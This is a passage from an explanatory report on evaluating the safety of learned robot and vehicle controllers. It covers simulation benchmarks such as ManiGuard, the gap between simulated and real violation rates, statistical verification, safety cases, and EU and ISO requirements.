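Hobbs and colleagues describe a save in May 2016, less than two years after Auto GCAS entered service on the F-16. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot did not respond to cockpit warnings or the instructor's radio calls. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance it would have covered in little more than three seconds at the average speed of that descent.

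One save doesn't show how often the system would fail to act. But engineers can test the recovery manoeuvre on purpose and check the calculation separately, without waiting for pilots to pass out, because both depend on the aircraft and the terrain and not on why the pilot stopped flying. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the verification of such a safeguard stays valid when someone changes the main controller. This is an advantage over crash statistics, which lose some of their value with every software release. They add that a safeguard is meant to increase confidence, not to replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

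Auto GCAS works partly because its constraint is simple. Hitting the ground is always wrong, and the ground doesn't move. A comparable rule for a driverless car might be to stay still while a school bus has its stop arm out. An independent safeguard with this rule could have overridden the faulty software of August 2025, since the cars had stopped for the bus before they moved. In principle, a similar rule could have kept the car out of the flood, because the car had detected the water, though stopping on a fast road is also risky. But if a car fails to recognise a construction zone, a safeguard that relies on the same perception system will let it drive in.

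## Can simulated tests predict unsafe behaviour on real robots?

The company with ten humanoids could run them for millions of hours in a simulator before it places any in a home. How much this helps depends on whether the company wants to rank several controllers to pick the best, or to estimate how often one controller will hurt someone. Suppose three controllers break a safety constraint in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated runs but in 10%, 20% and 30% of real ones. The simulated tests would rank the controllers correctly but underestimate each one's violation rate by a factor of ten.

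Researchers usually compare simulated and real results with the Pearson correlation r, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and about 0 when they show no linear trend. In this example r is 1, so a high correlation doesn't show that the simulated rates are right, though it is evidence that a simulator can rank controllers.

### Ranking controllers by task success

Simulators have become good at ranking robot controllers. Some of the newest are learned world models that generate camera images instead of solving equations of motion. The controller chooses an action based on a generated image, and the world model then generates the next image.

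*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight controllers this way. Each run started from the first camera images of a test in RoboArena, a leaderboard based on tests of real robots. A general-purpose AI model then scored the generated video from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. Across 4,186 runs, the controllers' scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. The rank correlation, which compares only the order, was 0.970. Swapping one pair of neighbours in a list of eight would give 0.976, so the two orders were almost identical.

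In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a world model for each task on about 600 recordings of a robot handling objects, which one person could collect in six hours. They tested controllers from different stages of training, starting each from the same 20 arrangements in the world model and on the real robot. The four tasks included threading a rope through clips and placing a mug on a plate. Simulated and real scores were strongly correlated on all four, although simulated scores were slightly too high on three. The starting arrangements came from the distribution the world model was trained on, so the result does not extend to unfamiliar ones.

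Neither study measured safety violations. When an object disappears or deforms in a *RoboWorld* video, the AI judge scores the controller on its progress up to that point. This avoids penalising the controller for the world model's errors, but a safety tester would want to know what happened next. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that video world models have trouble keeping objects consistent during sustained contact, which is when a robot arm can do damage.

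The researchers also edited the starting images to show places such as a mine tunnel and an operating room. Scores in these settings had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard, which comes from the original settings, so the controllers kept roughly the same order when the generated scenery changed. The researchers suggest that the method could support safe evaluation before robots go to such places, but no real robot worked in a mine.

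### Safety rules that a computer can check

A benchmark from August 2026 measures violations directly. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, designed 200 household tasks for a simulated robot arm, in six families. Each family has a safety rule that is separate from the goal:

| Family | Tasks | What the arm has to do | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | 55 | Pick an object out of crowded tableware | Nothing falls, topples or spills |
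| Cabinet | 35 | Put an object in a drawer | Neither the object nor the obstacle near the drawer falls or topples |
| Stack | 28 | Take an object from a stack | Nothing falls or topples |
| Lid | 30 | Put a lid on a container, then move it | The container stays on the table until it has its lid, and never falls |
| Jar | 26 | Close a jar, then lift it | The jar stays on the table until it is closed, and never falls or topples |
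| Dusty | 26 | Wipe out a container, then pour food into it | The robot never touches or drops the food |

They wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The rule for jars is

(on table W closed) and G(intact)

G means "always". W, or "weak until", means that the left side must hold until the right side does, though the right side may never hold. A robot that leaves the jar alone therefore obeys the rule.

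Before each run, software turns the rule into a small state machine. At every simulation step, this monitor reads from the simulator whether the jar is on the table, closed and upright. If the jar leaves the table while open, the monitor enters a "violated" state that it can never leave. A jar counts as toppled if it tilts more than 30°, and a liquid counts as spilled if more than 15% of its simulated particles leave the container. The monitor never intervenes, so a robot can break the rule and still complete its task.

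Each task has an original version and four variants, which change the target object's colour, the wording of the instruction, the objects' positions or the room. Across all tasks, that makes 1,000 scenarios. Peng and colleagues ran each of seven controllers three times on every scenario, and further experiments brought the total to more than 23,000 runs.

### Unsafe successes and idle robots

Four of the controllers were vision-language-action models fine-tuned on the benchmark's own demonstrations, and the monitor had classified all of those demonstrations as safe. In the original scenes, 6% to 21% of the models' successful runs still broke a rule, depending on the model. Two of the models, π0 and π0.5, succeeded about equally often (32.0% and 31.8%), but π0 broke a rule in 23.8% of its runs and π0.5 in 17.5%.

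The figures of 6% to 21% combine task families with very different results. Most of the successes were in Clutter, where the simulator never recorded a violation by any controller. According to the published counts, 12 of π0.5's 59 successes in the other families were unsafe (20%), as were 25 of the 33 by Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 (76%).

The other three controllers were off-the-shelf models without this fine-tuning. They completed at most 1.8% of their runs, yet 78% to 83% contained no violation. In at least half of those apparently safe runs, the arm never touched any task object. In runs where it did touch one, it went on to break a rule 30% to 54% of the time.

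Peng and colleagues separate these two effects with a simple product:

violation rate = share of runs with contact × violation rate in those runs

For π0, the product was 56.3% × 29.6% = 16.7% before fine-tuning and 95.8% × 24.8% = 23.8% after. The model's violation rate when it acted fell, but its overall violation rate rose because it acted far more often.

More demonstrations of the same kind did not reliably reduce violations. When π0.5 was trained on 8, 20, 32 or 40 demonstrations per Cabinet task, it broke the rule in 35%, 32%, 42% and 30% of its runs with contact, respectively. Adding the safety rule to the instruction reduced violations in Jar for all three models tested, but had no consistent effect in Stack.

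### The same tasks on a real arm

Peng and colleagues then compared simulated and real runs of π0, π0.5 and GR00T. They used one Clutter task and a shortened Cabinet task that ended once the drawer was open. Each model attempted each task in its original scene and in changed scenes, where either the target object looked different or the objects had moved. They did 30 simulated and 30 real runs for each of the twelve combinations of model, task and scene condition.

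Across the twelve cells, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success, meaning success without a violation. For the violation rate it was 0.09. These are the violation rates, with the simulated figure first and the real one second:

| Task and scene | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 13% |
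| Clutter, changed | 0% / 57% | 0% / 67% | 0% / 53% |
| Cabinet, original | 20% / 13% | 30% / 13% | 40% / 70% |
| Cabinet, changed | 13% / 63% | 20% / 47% | 30% / 13% |

Nearly all of the overall gap comes from the changed scenes. In the original scenes, the models broke a rule in 27 of 180 simulated runs and 33 of 180 real ones. In the changed scenes, violations fell to 19 of 180 runs in the simulator but rose to 90 of 180 on the real arm.

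In Peng and colleagues' tests, the policy ranking that held in both simulation and reality was by safe success, with π0.5 first, π0 second and GR00T last in all four rows of the table. They conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer, but not how unsafe it is. The first half of that conclusion is too strong, because safe success depends heavily on whether the robot can do the task at all. A competent controller can lead this ranking even if it often knocks things over.

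The models' ranking by violation rate in simulation did not match their ranking on the real arm. In the changed Cabinet scenes, the order was exactly reversed. π0.5 had the lowest violation rate in simulation and GR00T the highest, but on the real arm GR00T had the lowest, mostly because it failed without knocking anything over. Across the whole table, six pairs of models had different violation rates in simulation, and only two of those pairs were in the same order on the real arm.

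### What twelve cells can show

The correlation of 0.09 is imprecise because it comes from only twelve cells. If the cells were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the data do not rule out a moderate relationship. But the cells are not fully independent, since they share three models, two tasks and one type of robot. Every simulated rate in Clutter was zero, so only the six Cabinet cells can show whether simulated and real rates rise together.

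The comparison is much stronger evidence that a model can break a rule often on real robots even if it never does so in simulated tests. In the changed Clutter scenes, the models broke the rule in none of 90 simulated runs but in 53 of 90 real ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear why. The automatic monitor judged the simulated runs, but a human operator judged the real ones. The operator may have counted a cup that tipped and settled back, which the monitor would ignore under its 45° limit for dry objects in Clutter. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. The result therefore reflects differences in the scenes and the judging as well as errors in the simulator.

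Physics could also make violations harder to predict than success. Suppose the arm brushes against a glass with base radius b at a height h above the table. The glass slides if the friction coefficient between it and the table is below b/h, and tips if the coefficient is higher. With b = 3 cm and h = 10 cm, the threshold is 0.3. If the real coefficient is 0.35 but the simulator uses 0.25, every such glass will slide in simulation and fall over in reality. The arm may pick up its target either way, so the error may not affect task success. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

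Simulation reproduced some kinds of unsafe behaviour. GR00T sometimes opened the drawer only after knocking over the object in front of it, both in the simulator and on the real arm. Engineers can use simulated runs to find and fix such failures, even if they occur more or less often in simulation than on the real robot.

### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

One way to get a trustworthy rate from an imperfect simulator is to measure its error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim. The tester sets up some situations both in the simulator and in reality, runs the controller in each pair, and runs many more situations in the simulator alone. The estimate of the real average is then

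average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

The paper applies this formula to task scores, but it would also work for constraint violations. Suppose a simulated robot breaks a constraint in 5% of 10,000 runs. In 60 paired trials, the simulated robot breaks the constraint three times and the real one twelve times. The correction is (12 − 3)/60, or 15 percentage points, so the estimated real violation rate is 20%.

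With enough simulated runs, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences between paired real and simulated scores. If the two sets of scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ across trials, the differences have a variance of 2(1 − ρ)σ². This is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. Otherwise, the tester does at least as well using the real scores alone. Because ρ is the correlation across individual trials of one controller, it can be low even when the simulator ranks the average scores of different controllers very well.

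Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72, SureSim saved just over 25% of the real trials needed for an equally precise result. For a second controller, with a correlation of 0.59, it saved just over 20%.

When they left out the hardest of the second controller's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the savings disappeared. The simulator distinguished the hard position from the easy ones, but it could not predict which trials from the easy positions would go badly.

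SureSim's main attraction is that its confidence interval stays valid even when the simulator is poor. But the guarantee assumes that the test situations are drawn independently from those the robot will meet in use. The experiments only approximated this, because the additional simulated objects came from a public collection of 3D models.

SureSim would not have saved any real trials in the changed Clutter scenes, because the simulated violation score there is always zero and each paired difference is just the real result. The simulator could also miss rare violations. Even if it misses none in 60 paired runs, the zero-failure bound is still consistent with it missing one in up to 5% of runs, and another million simulated runs would not lower that figure.

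### Bounding the gap between two models

SureSim corrects an average after the tests. A designer who wants a guarantee needs a limit on the model error at each step, before choosing the controller. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, calculate such a limit for the difference between a simple mathematical model f and a detailed simulator f̂ that includes random effects w. For each component of the state, they look for a function γ such that

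|average of f̂(x, u, w) over w − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

To find γ, the researchers sample states densely enough that every possible state is close to a sampled one. From each sampled state, they run the simulator many times with each action and compare the average next state with the simple model's prediction. They fit γ above the measured differences and add margins for the states between samples and for the limited number of runs. The designer can then use γ as the disturbance bound when building a robust controller on the simple model.

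A simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, ran two controllers in a room with obstacles. The controller based on an earlier version of the method, which ignored random effects, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The theorem gives a probability of about 96% that the robot's expected path reaches the target and avoids the obstacles.

A robot's expected path can be safe even when its individual runs are not. If a robot hits the shelving on the left in half its runs and on the right in the other half, its average path goes straight down the aisle. The printed bound also looks wrong. It allows a position error of about 11 cm in each hundredth of a second, but the robot can travel at most 1 cm in that time. No controller could correct an error that large at every step, so the 1,000 runs are better evidence than the stated probability.

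Even with a correct γ, the step from the simulator to reality remains:

|real − simple model| ≤ |real − simulator| + |simulator − simple model|

The method limits only the last term. Sangeerth and colleagues assume the detailed simulator closely matches the real robot and leave measuring the gap on real data to future work. SPiDR's theorem has a similar unmeasured term for the difference between its simulators and the real robot.

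### Statistical verification before deployment

Simulated tests can also support a formal statistical claim about a finished controller. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, alternate between training a neural network and testing it:

1. Choose a region of starting states and a distribution of disturbances, such as sensor noise.
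2. Train the network on a set of situations drawn from them.
3. Test it on new random situations. If it breaks a constraint or performs too poorly in any of them, add those situations to the training set and train again.
4. If it passes, enlarge the region and repeat.

A network that passes has a violation probability of at most 1%, with 99% confidence. If no failures are allowed, this takes 459 runs, because a network that fails 1% of the time would pass them all with probability 0.99^459, which is just under 0.01. The claim covers runs of a fixed length in that simulator, with random starting points in the chosen region and disturbances from the chosen distribution.

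They applied the method to a cart that balances a pole and to a drone. For the cart, the final region was about 6 times as large as the one they could certify mathematically from a linear model, and for the drone it was about 224 times as large. Controllers trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with domain randomisation failed the test, with violation rates between 3% and 54%.

On the real drone, the mathematically certified controller failed when a large fan disturbed the air, while the statistically verified networks completed the course. This is good evidence in favour of training and testing, because many runs in a detailed simulator were more useful than a proof about a crude model. But Curcio and colleagues made only a few flights and flew no controller that had failed the statistical test, so the experiment can't show how well the test separates safe controllers from unsafe ones.

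After the first round, the networks passed the test in a small starting region, but some still failed in later trials. One could not balance the pole when the researchers deployed it, and neither of the first-round drone networks could complete a course in a second, more detailed simulator. These trials may have taken the robots outside the small region, in which case the certificate did not apply. Curcio and colleagues propose measuring readiness by the size of the verified region, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two machines.

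Simulation can support a stricter limit. About 460 million simulated runs without a violation would show with 99% confidence that the violation probability in simulation is at most 10⁻⁸, and a large computing cluster could probably run that many for a simple robot. But if the simulator misses a real violation in one run out of 1,000, the real violation rate is at least 0.1%, however many simulated runs are clean.

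## What should a safety evaluation of a learned controller report?

Proofs, simulated runs, tests on real robots and records of use all provide evidence about a learned controller, but each covers different conditions. A violation rate means little unless the reader also knows where the robot ran, what counted as a violation and how many runs there were.

In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a June 2026 review of robots that handle objects, Kim, Park and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. Formal evidence is a conclusion proved from stated assumptions, statistical evidence is a limit on the probability of failure, and empirical evidence is what happened in particular tests. They warn that evidence about one part of a system does not carry over to another. For example, a verified plan for moving a glass does not limit how hard the gripper squeezes it.

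### The conditions behind a result

The evaluation should define the robot's operating domain with limits that someone can check, such as a dry concrete floor with a slope of at most 2%, loads up to 50 kg, a top speed of 2 m/s, a delay of at most 0.1 s before the brakes respond, and adults on foot but no children. It should also name the robot, sensors and software version. A phrase such as "warehouse use" is too vague, because a buyer may assume that a test in an empty aisle covers a busy loading bay. The evaluation should also explain what keeps the robot inside its domain, because a dry-floor limit doesn't protect anyone if nothing stops the robot from driving onto a wet floor.

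Each safety constraint needs a numerical limit and a method of measurement. Kim and colleagues describe a method that counts a run as a failure if the contact force stays above 30 newtons for three steps in a row. A blow lasting a tenth of a second can pass this test if the robot measures force ten times a second, but fails it at 1,000 measurements a second, so two laboratories could report very different violation rates for identical behaviour. Developers should fix the constraints before the tests so that nobody can reclassify a collision as harmless contact afterwards.

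If the evaluation includes a guarantee, it should give the disturbance bound and the measurements behind it. Suppose engineers measure 200 stops, the weakest at 2.3 m/s², and prove that the robot is safe if its brakes always deliver at least 2 m/s². They can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1.5% of comparable stops are weaker than 2.3 m/s², by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The gap between 2.3 and 2 m/s² gives some protection, but how much depends on what they know about the brakes, such as how fast the pads wear. A bound reported without this background may have been chosen only because it made the proof work. For a controller without a proof, the developer should report the ranges of mass, friction and delay used in training, so that readers can compare them with measurements from the real robot.

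### What to count

An evaluation should report task success and safety in separate columns. Kim and colleagues separate safe successes from unsafe ones and safe failures from unsafe ones, as does ManiGuard. The violation rate also needs a suitable denominator, because a robot that rarely acts or rarely meets anyone has few chances to do harm. If a robot meets a person on only 20 of 1,000 deliveries and commits one violation, during one of those encounters, its violation rate is one in 1,000 deliveries but one in 20 encounters. Someone who plans to use the robot in a busier building needs the rate per encounter.

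A count treats a brush against a sleeve and a broken wrist the same, so the evaluation should also report the highest force or impact speed and describe the worst runs. An average over many runs can hide one terrible run, and an average within a run can hide a dangerous moment. If an arm wipes a table for a minute with a steady force of 5 newtons, but presses on someone's hand with 200 newtons for a tenth of a second of that time, its mean force is still only 5.3 newtons.

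Testers should also make conditions steadily worse, with weaker brakes, longer delays or heavier loads, until the robot breaks a constraint. A good result under normal conditions doesn't show how close the robot is to failing. Kim and colleagues add that robustness tests are safety evidence only if they are explicitly linked to a hazard. A robot that still picks the right cup in dim light is robust, but a safety test would check whether it still detects a hand beside the cup.

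If a filter or fallback protects the robot, the evaluation should report how often it intervenes. Suppose a filter fails once in every 10,000 times the robot needs it. That is one failure in 10,000 hours if the robot needs it once an hour, but one in 100 hours if the robot needs it 100 times an hour. A low violation rate with frequent interventions suggests a good filter around a poor controller. The evaluation should also report late interventions and violations during recovery, which a recovery rate can hide.

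The evaluation should report every rate separately for each condition, with a confidence interval. The interval is misleading if the developers used the same runs to choose the controller. Suppose they train 20 versions that each break a constraint in 5% of runs, and test each version 30 times. There is a 99% chance that at least one version will complete all 30 runs without breaking a constraint, although it is no safer than the others. The developers should therefore test the version they choose on a new set of runs and calculate the interval from those.

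Testers should then deliberately break the guarantee's assumptions. They can cover a camera, delay the commands or wet the floor, and record how long the robot takes to detect the problem, how long it takes to reach a safe state and what it hits on the way. Without these tests, a reader may wrongly assume that the robot will stop safely whenever its guarantee no longer applies.

### Two warehouse robots: an invented example

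Suppose a company has to choose between two delivery robots, A and B. Both complete 95% of their deliveries. Their brakes deliver 4 m/s² on a dry floor and 2 m/s² on a wet one. Commands normally take effect after 0.1 s, but after 0.3 s when the network is busy. Engineers stage encounters in which a dummy steps into the aisle, and they count any contact with it while the robot is moving as a violation:

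| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 95% | 95% |
| Speed | 2 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Distance at which it brakes | 1.0 m | 1.2 m |
| Violations, dry floor, normal delay | 5 of 5,000 (0.1%) | 20 of 5,000 (0.4%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.03–0.23% | 0.24–0.62% |
| Violations, wet floor, long delay | 40 of 400 (10%) | 2 of 400 (0.5%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 7–13% | 0.1–1.8% |

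Robot A has the better camera. On a dry floor, contact happens only when a robot fails to see a half-hidden dummy, and B fails to see it four times as often as A. A hits the dummy at 2 m/s and B at 1.5 m/s, so if the robots weigh the same, each of A's impacts has about 1.8 times the energy. That reduces A's advantage but doesn't remove it.

On a wet floor with the long delay, A travels 0.6 m before its brakes respond and needs another metre to stop. It gives the brake command only 1 m from the dummy, so if the dummy stays in its path, A is still moving at about 1.5 m/s when it hits it. In the other 90% of encounters, the dummy had already crossed the aisle or A was driving slowly. B needs 1.01 m to stop and has 1.2 m.

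The stopping-distance formula also gives the minimum braking each robot needs. With the normal delay, A needs 2.5 m/s² and B needs 1.1 m/s². With the long delay, B needs 1.5 m/s². A needs 5 m/s², which is more than its brakes deliver even on a dry floor, so a busy network alone is enough to make A unsafe.

Which robot is safer depends on where the company will use it. Suppose for simplicity that wet floors and long delays always occur together, in a share q of encounters. The violation rates are then

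A: 0.1% × (1 − q) + 10% × q

B: 0.4% × (1 − q) + 0.5% × q

A and B have equal violation rates when q is about 3%. In a heated storage hall where q is 1%, the rates are 0.2% for A and 0.4% for B. In a loading bay where rain blows in and q is 10%, they are 1.1% for A and 0.4% for B. Because there were few violations, the true break-even point could plausibly lie anywhere from 1% to 5%. B is therefore clearly the better choice for the loading bay, but A's advantage in the hall is less certain.

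Pooling all 5,400 encounters would give 0.8% for A and 0.4% for B. That comparison is useless to the company because it depends on how many wet tests the engineers happened to run.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument of the kind Waymo uses to assess its software. It starts with a main claim that names the operating domain and the acceptable risk. Narrower claims support it, each with its own evidence and assumptions. Kim and colleagues point to Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing such arguments as diagrams, and to AMLAS, a process for building them for machine learning components.

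Take a delivery robot with a robust safety filter. A proof shows that the robot cannot touch anyone if it sees the person, its commands arrive on time, its brakes are strong enough and the person moves no faster than the designer assumed. Any contact therefore requires at least one of these assumptions to fail:

P(contact) ≤ P(person not seen) + P(command late) + P(brakes too weak) + P(person too fast)

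The sum is valid even if the failures are related. If tests support limits of 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.05% per encounter, the probability of contact is at most 0.18%. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, all four hold with at least 80% confidence. More than half of the total comes from the sensors, so a better camera would help far more than a tighter proof about braking. The proof is still useful because it breaks a vague question about safety into four quantities engineers can measure.

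Kim and colleagues argue that the sim-to-real gap should be part of the safety argument. Developers usually check whether a controller still succeeds at its task on the real robot, but a controller can place objects as accurately as it did in simulation while pressing too hard. A safeguard that was fast enough in simulation can also respond too late on real hardware. A safety case that claims simulated violation rates are close to real ones would therefore need evidence for that claim, such as paired trials. The claim would have failed for ManiGuard's changed Clutter scenes, which had no violations in simulation but many on real hardware.

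This demand is sensible, but the review doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. It finds that most research on these robots offers only empirical results. It also recommends revising the safety case whenever the robot, its sensors or its model changes and, after deployment, recording near misses and tasks the robot completed unsafely.

Safety cases have an obvious weakness because the developer usually writes them and wants a favourable conclusion. A well-organised argument can also leave out a hazard nobody thought of. Waymo had a safety case and still released software that drove its cars past stopped school buses.

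### What laws and technical standards require

A law binds manufacturers, while a technical standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer makes it compulsory. None of the main texts requires a mathematical proof that covers the whole robot:

| Text | Status | Main requirement | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Risk assessment and protective measures | Extra rules, and outside assessment if machine learning performs a safety function |
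| ISO 10218:2025 (industrial robots) | Published | Protective functions, with tests | Controlled by the functions that stop or limit the robot |
| ISO 25785-1 (self-balancing industrial robots) | Committee draft in June 2026 | Safety requirements, still under discussion | Not settled |
| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | Published | Analysis, testing and an argument about remaining risk | Includes errors of perception and judgement |
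| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Published | A safety case | The safety case must cover it |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers most industrial robots but not cars. Manufacturers must assess the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, remove hazards by design where they can, and protect people from the hazards that remain. If the state of the art does not allow them to meet one of the regulation's objectives, they must come as close as possible.

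Self-propelled machines must brake safely under "all the operating, load, speed, ground and gradient conditions allowed for". For example, a robot sold for use on wet floors must be able to stop on them. This requirement is close to the robustness that control theorists aim for, but the manufacturer chooses which conditions to allow, so it can also comply by selling the robot for a narrower range of conditions. An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or detect people and obstacles, and some machines must do both.

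Extra rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space and allow data on safety-related decisions to be stored for a year. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists machine learning systems that perform safety functions among products that need outside assessment. A learned controller that relies on a conventional filter for all its safety functions appears to fall outside that category, which gives manufacturers a reason to use such a filter.

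The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". The term could cover only machines that keep learning in use, or it could also cover machines whose training ends before sale, which include most learned controllers. Cristal Standards (2025) calls this a grey area.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was also due to set requirements for AI safety components in machines, covering matters such as data quality and cybersecurity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 changed that plan. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the new regulation, the European Commission must now write these requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

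In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of European trade unions that workers will lack equivalent protection until then. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, with no record that would explain why. The change causes less delay than they suggest, because the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the same date for the Act's rules on AI in other regulated products. Their point about records is stronger, because the Machinery Regulation requires decision data to be stored only so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks, and it gives the forklift driver no right to see the data.

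ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their integration into workplaces, but BSI, the British standards body, notes that it does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard requires protective functions, such as a reliable stop or a monitored speed limit, and checks that they work. According to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 also incorporates an earlier specification that limits force and pressure during contact with people. These protections suit learned controllers well because they have to work whatever program moves the arm.

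Walking robots don't fit this approach, because cutting the power can make them fall over. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. The draft excludes homes and places open to the public. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by working group member Novanta, gives a three-year timeline that began in July 2025, so the standard may not appear until mid-2028. Meanwhile, Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a projection of more than 50,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2026.

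A different standard for legged robots, ISO 18646-5, came out in July 2026 (DIN, *ISO 18646-5*, 2026). Its tests measure how well the robots walk. ISS's *ISO/FDIS 18646-5* (2026), which describes the final draft, states that the standard is not intended for verifying safety requirements, so a good result is not evidence that a robot is safe around people.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise even though nothing has malfunctioned, such as when software misreads a construction zone. Developers have to test the conditions known to trigger such errors, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600 requires a safety case but does not set a particular test to pass or number of miles to drive. These two standards come closest to the kind of evaluation described here because they require developers to explain why their evidence is sufficient.

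### Would such demands keep useful robots out of service?

There are good reasons not to require the same amount of evidence for every robot. A small manufacturer may be unable to stage thousands of encounters, and nobody requires a measured violation rate before a person drives a forklift. If a robot would take over dangerous work, every extra year of testing means more injuries to the people still doing it. A manufacturer can reduce the evidence it needs by first limiting how much harm its robot can do.

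A speed limit in the loading bay could help Robot A. If it drives at 1.4 m/s there and still brakes 1 m from the dummy, it stops within 0.91 m on a wet floor, even with the long delay. If the bay makes up a tenth of each route, trips take about 4% longer. Robot A would then probably be the safer robot in both places, but the engineers would have to test it again at the new speed.

A limit on force makes unexpected contact less harmful, so the designer needs less evidence about how people move. But a weak arm cannot lift heavy boxes, and it is still dangerous if it holds a knife. Limiting the domain avoids this problem. A company can start with a strong robot in a fenced area and let it work among people only once there is enough evidence from tests and use.

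Speed limits protect people less from a humanoid than from a delivery robot, because they don't limit the energy released in a fall. A 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 m in a fall releases about 470 joules, however slowly it was walking. A 50 kg delivery robot moving at 1.4 m/s has about 49 joules of kinetic energy. Until the manufacturer can show that the humanoid rarely falls, the most reliable protection is to keep people beyond the distance it can reach when it falls.
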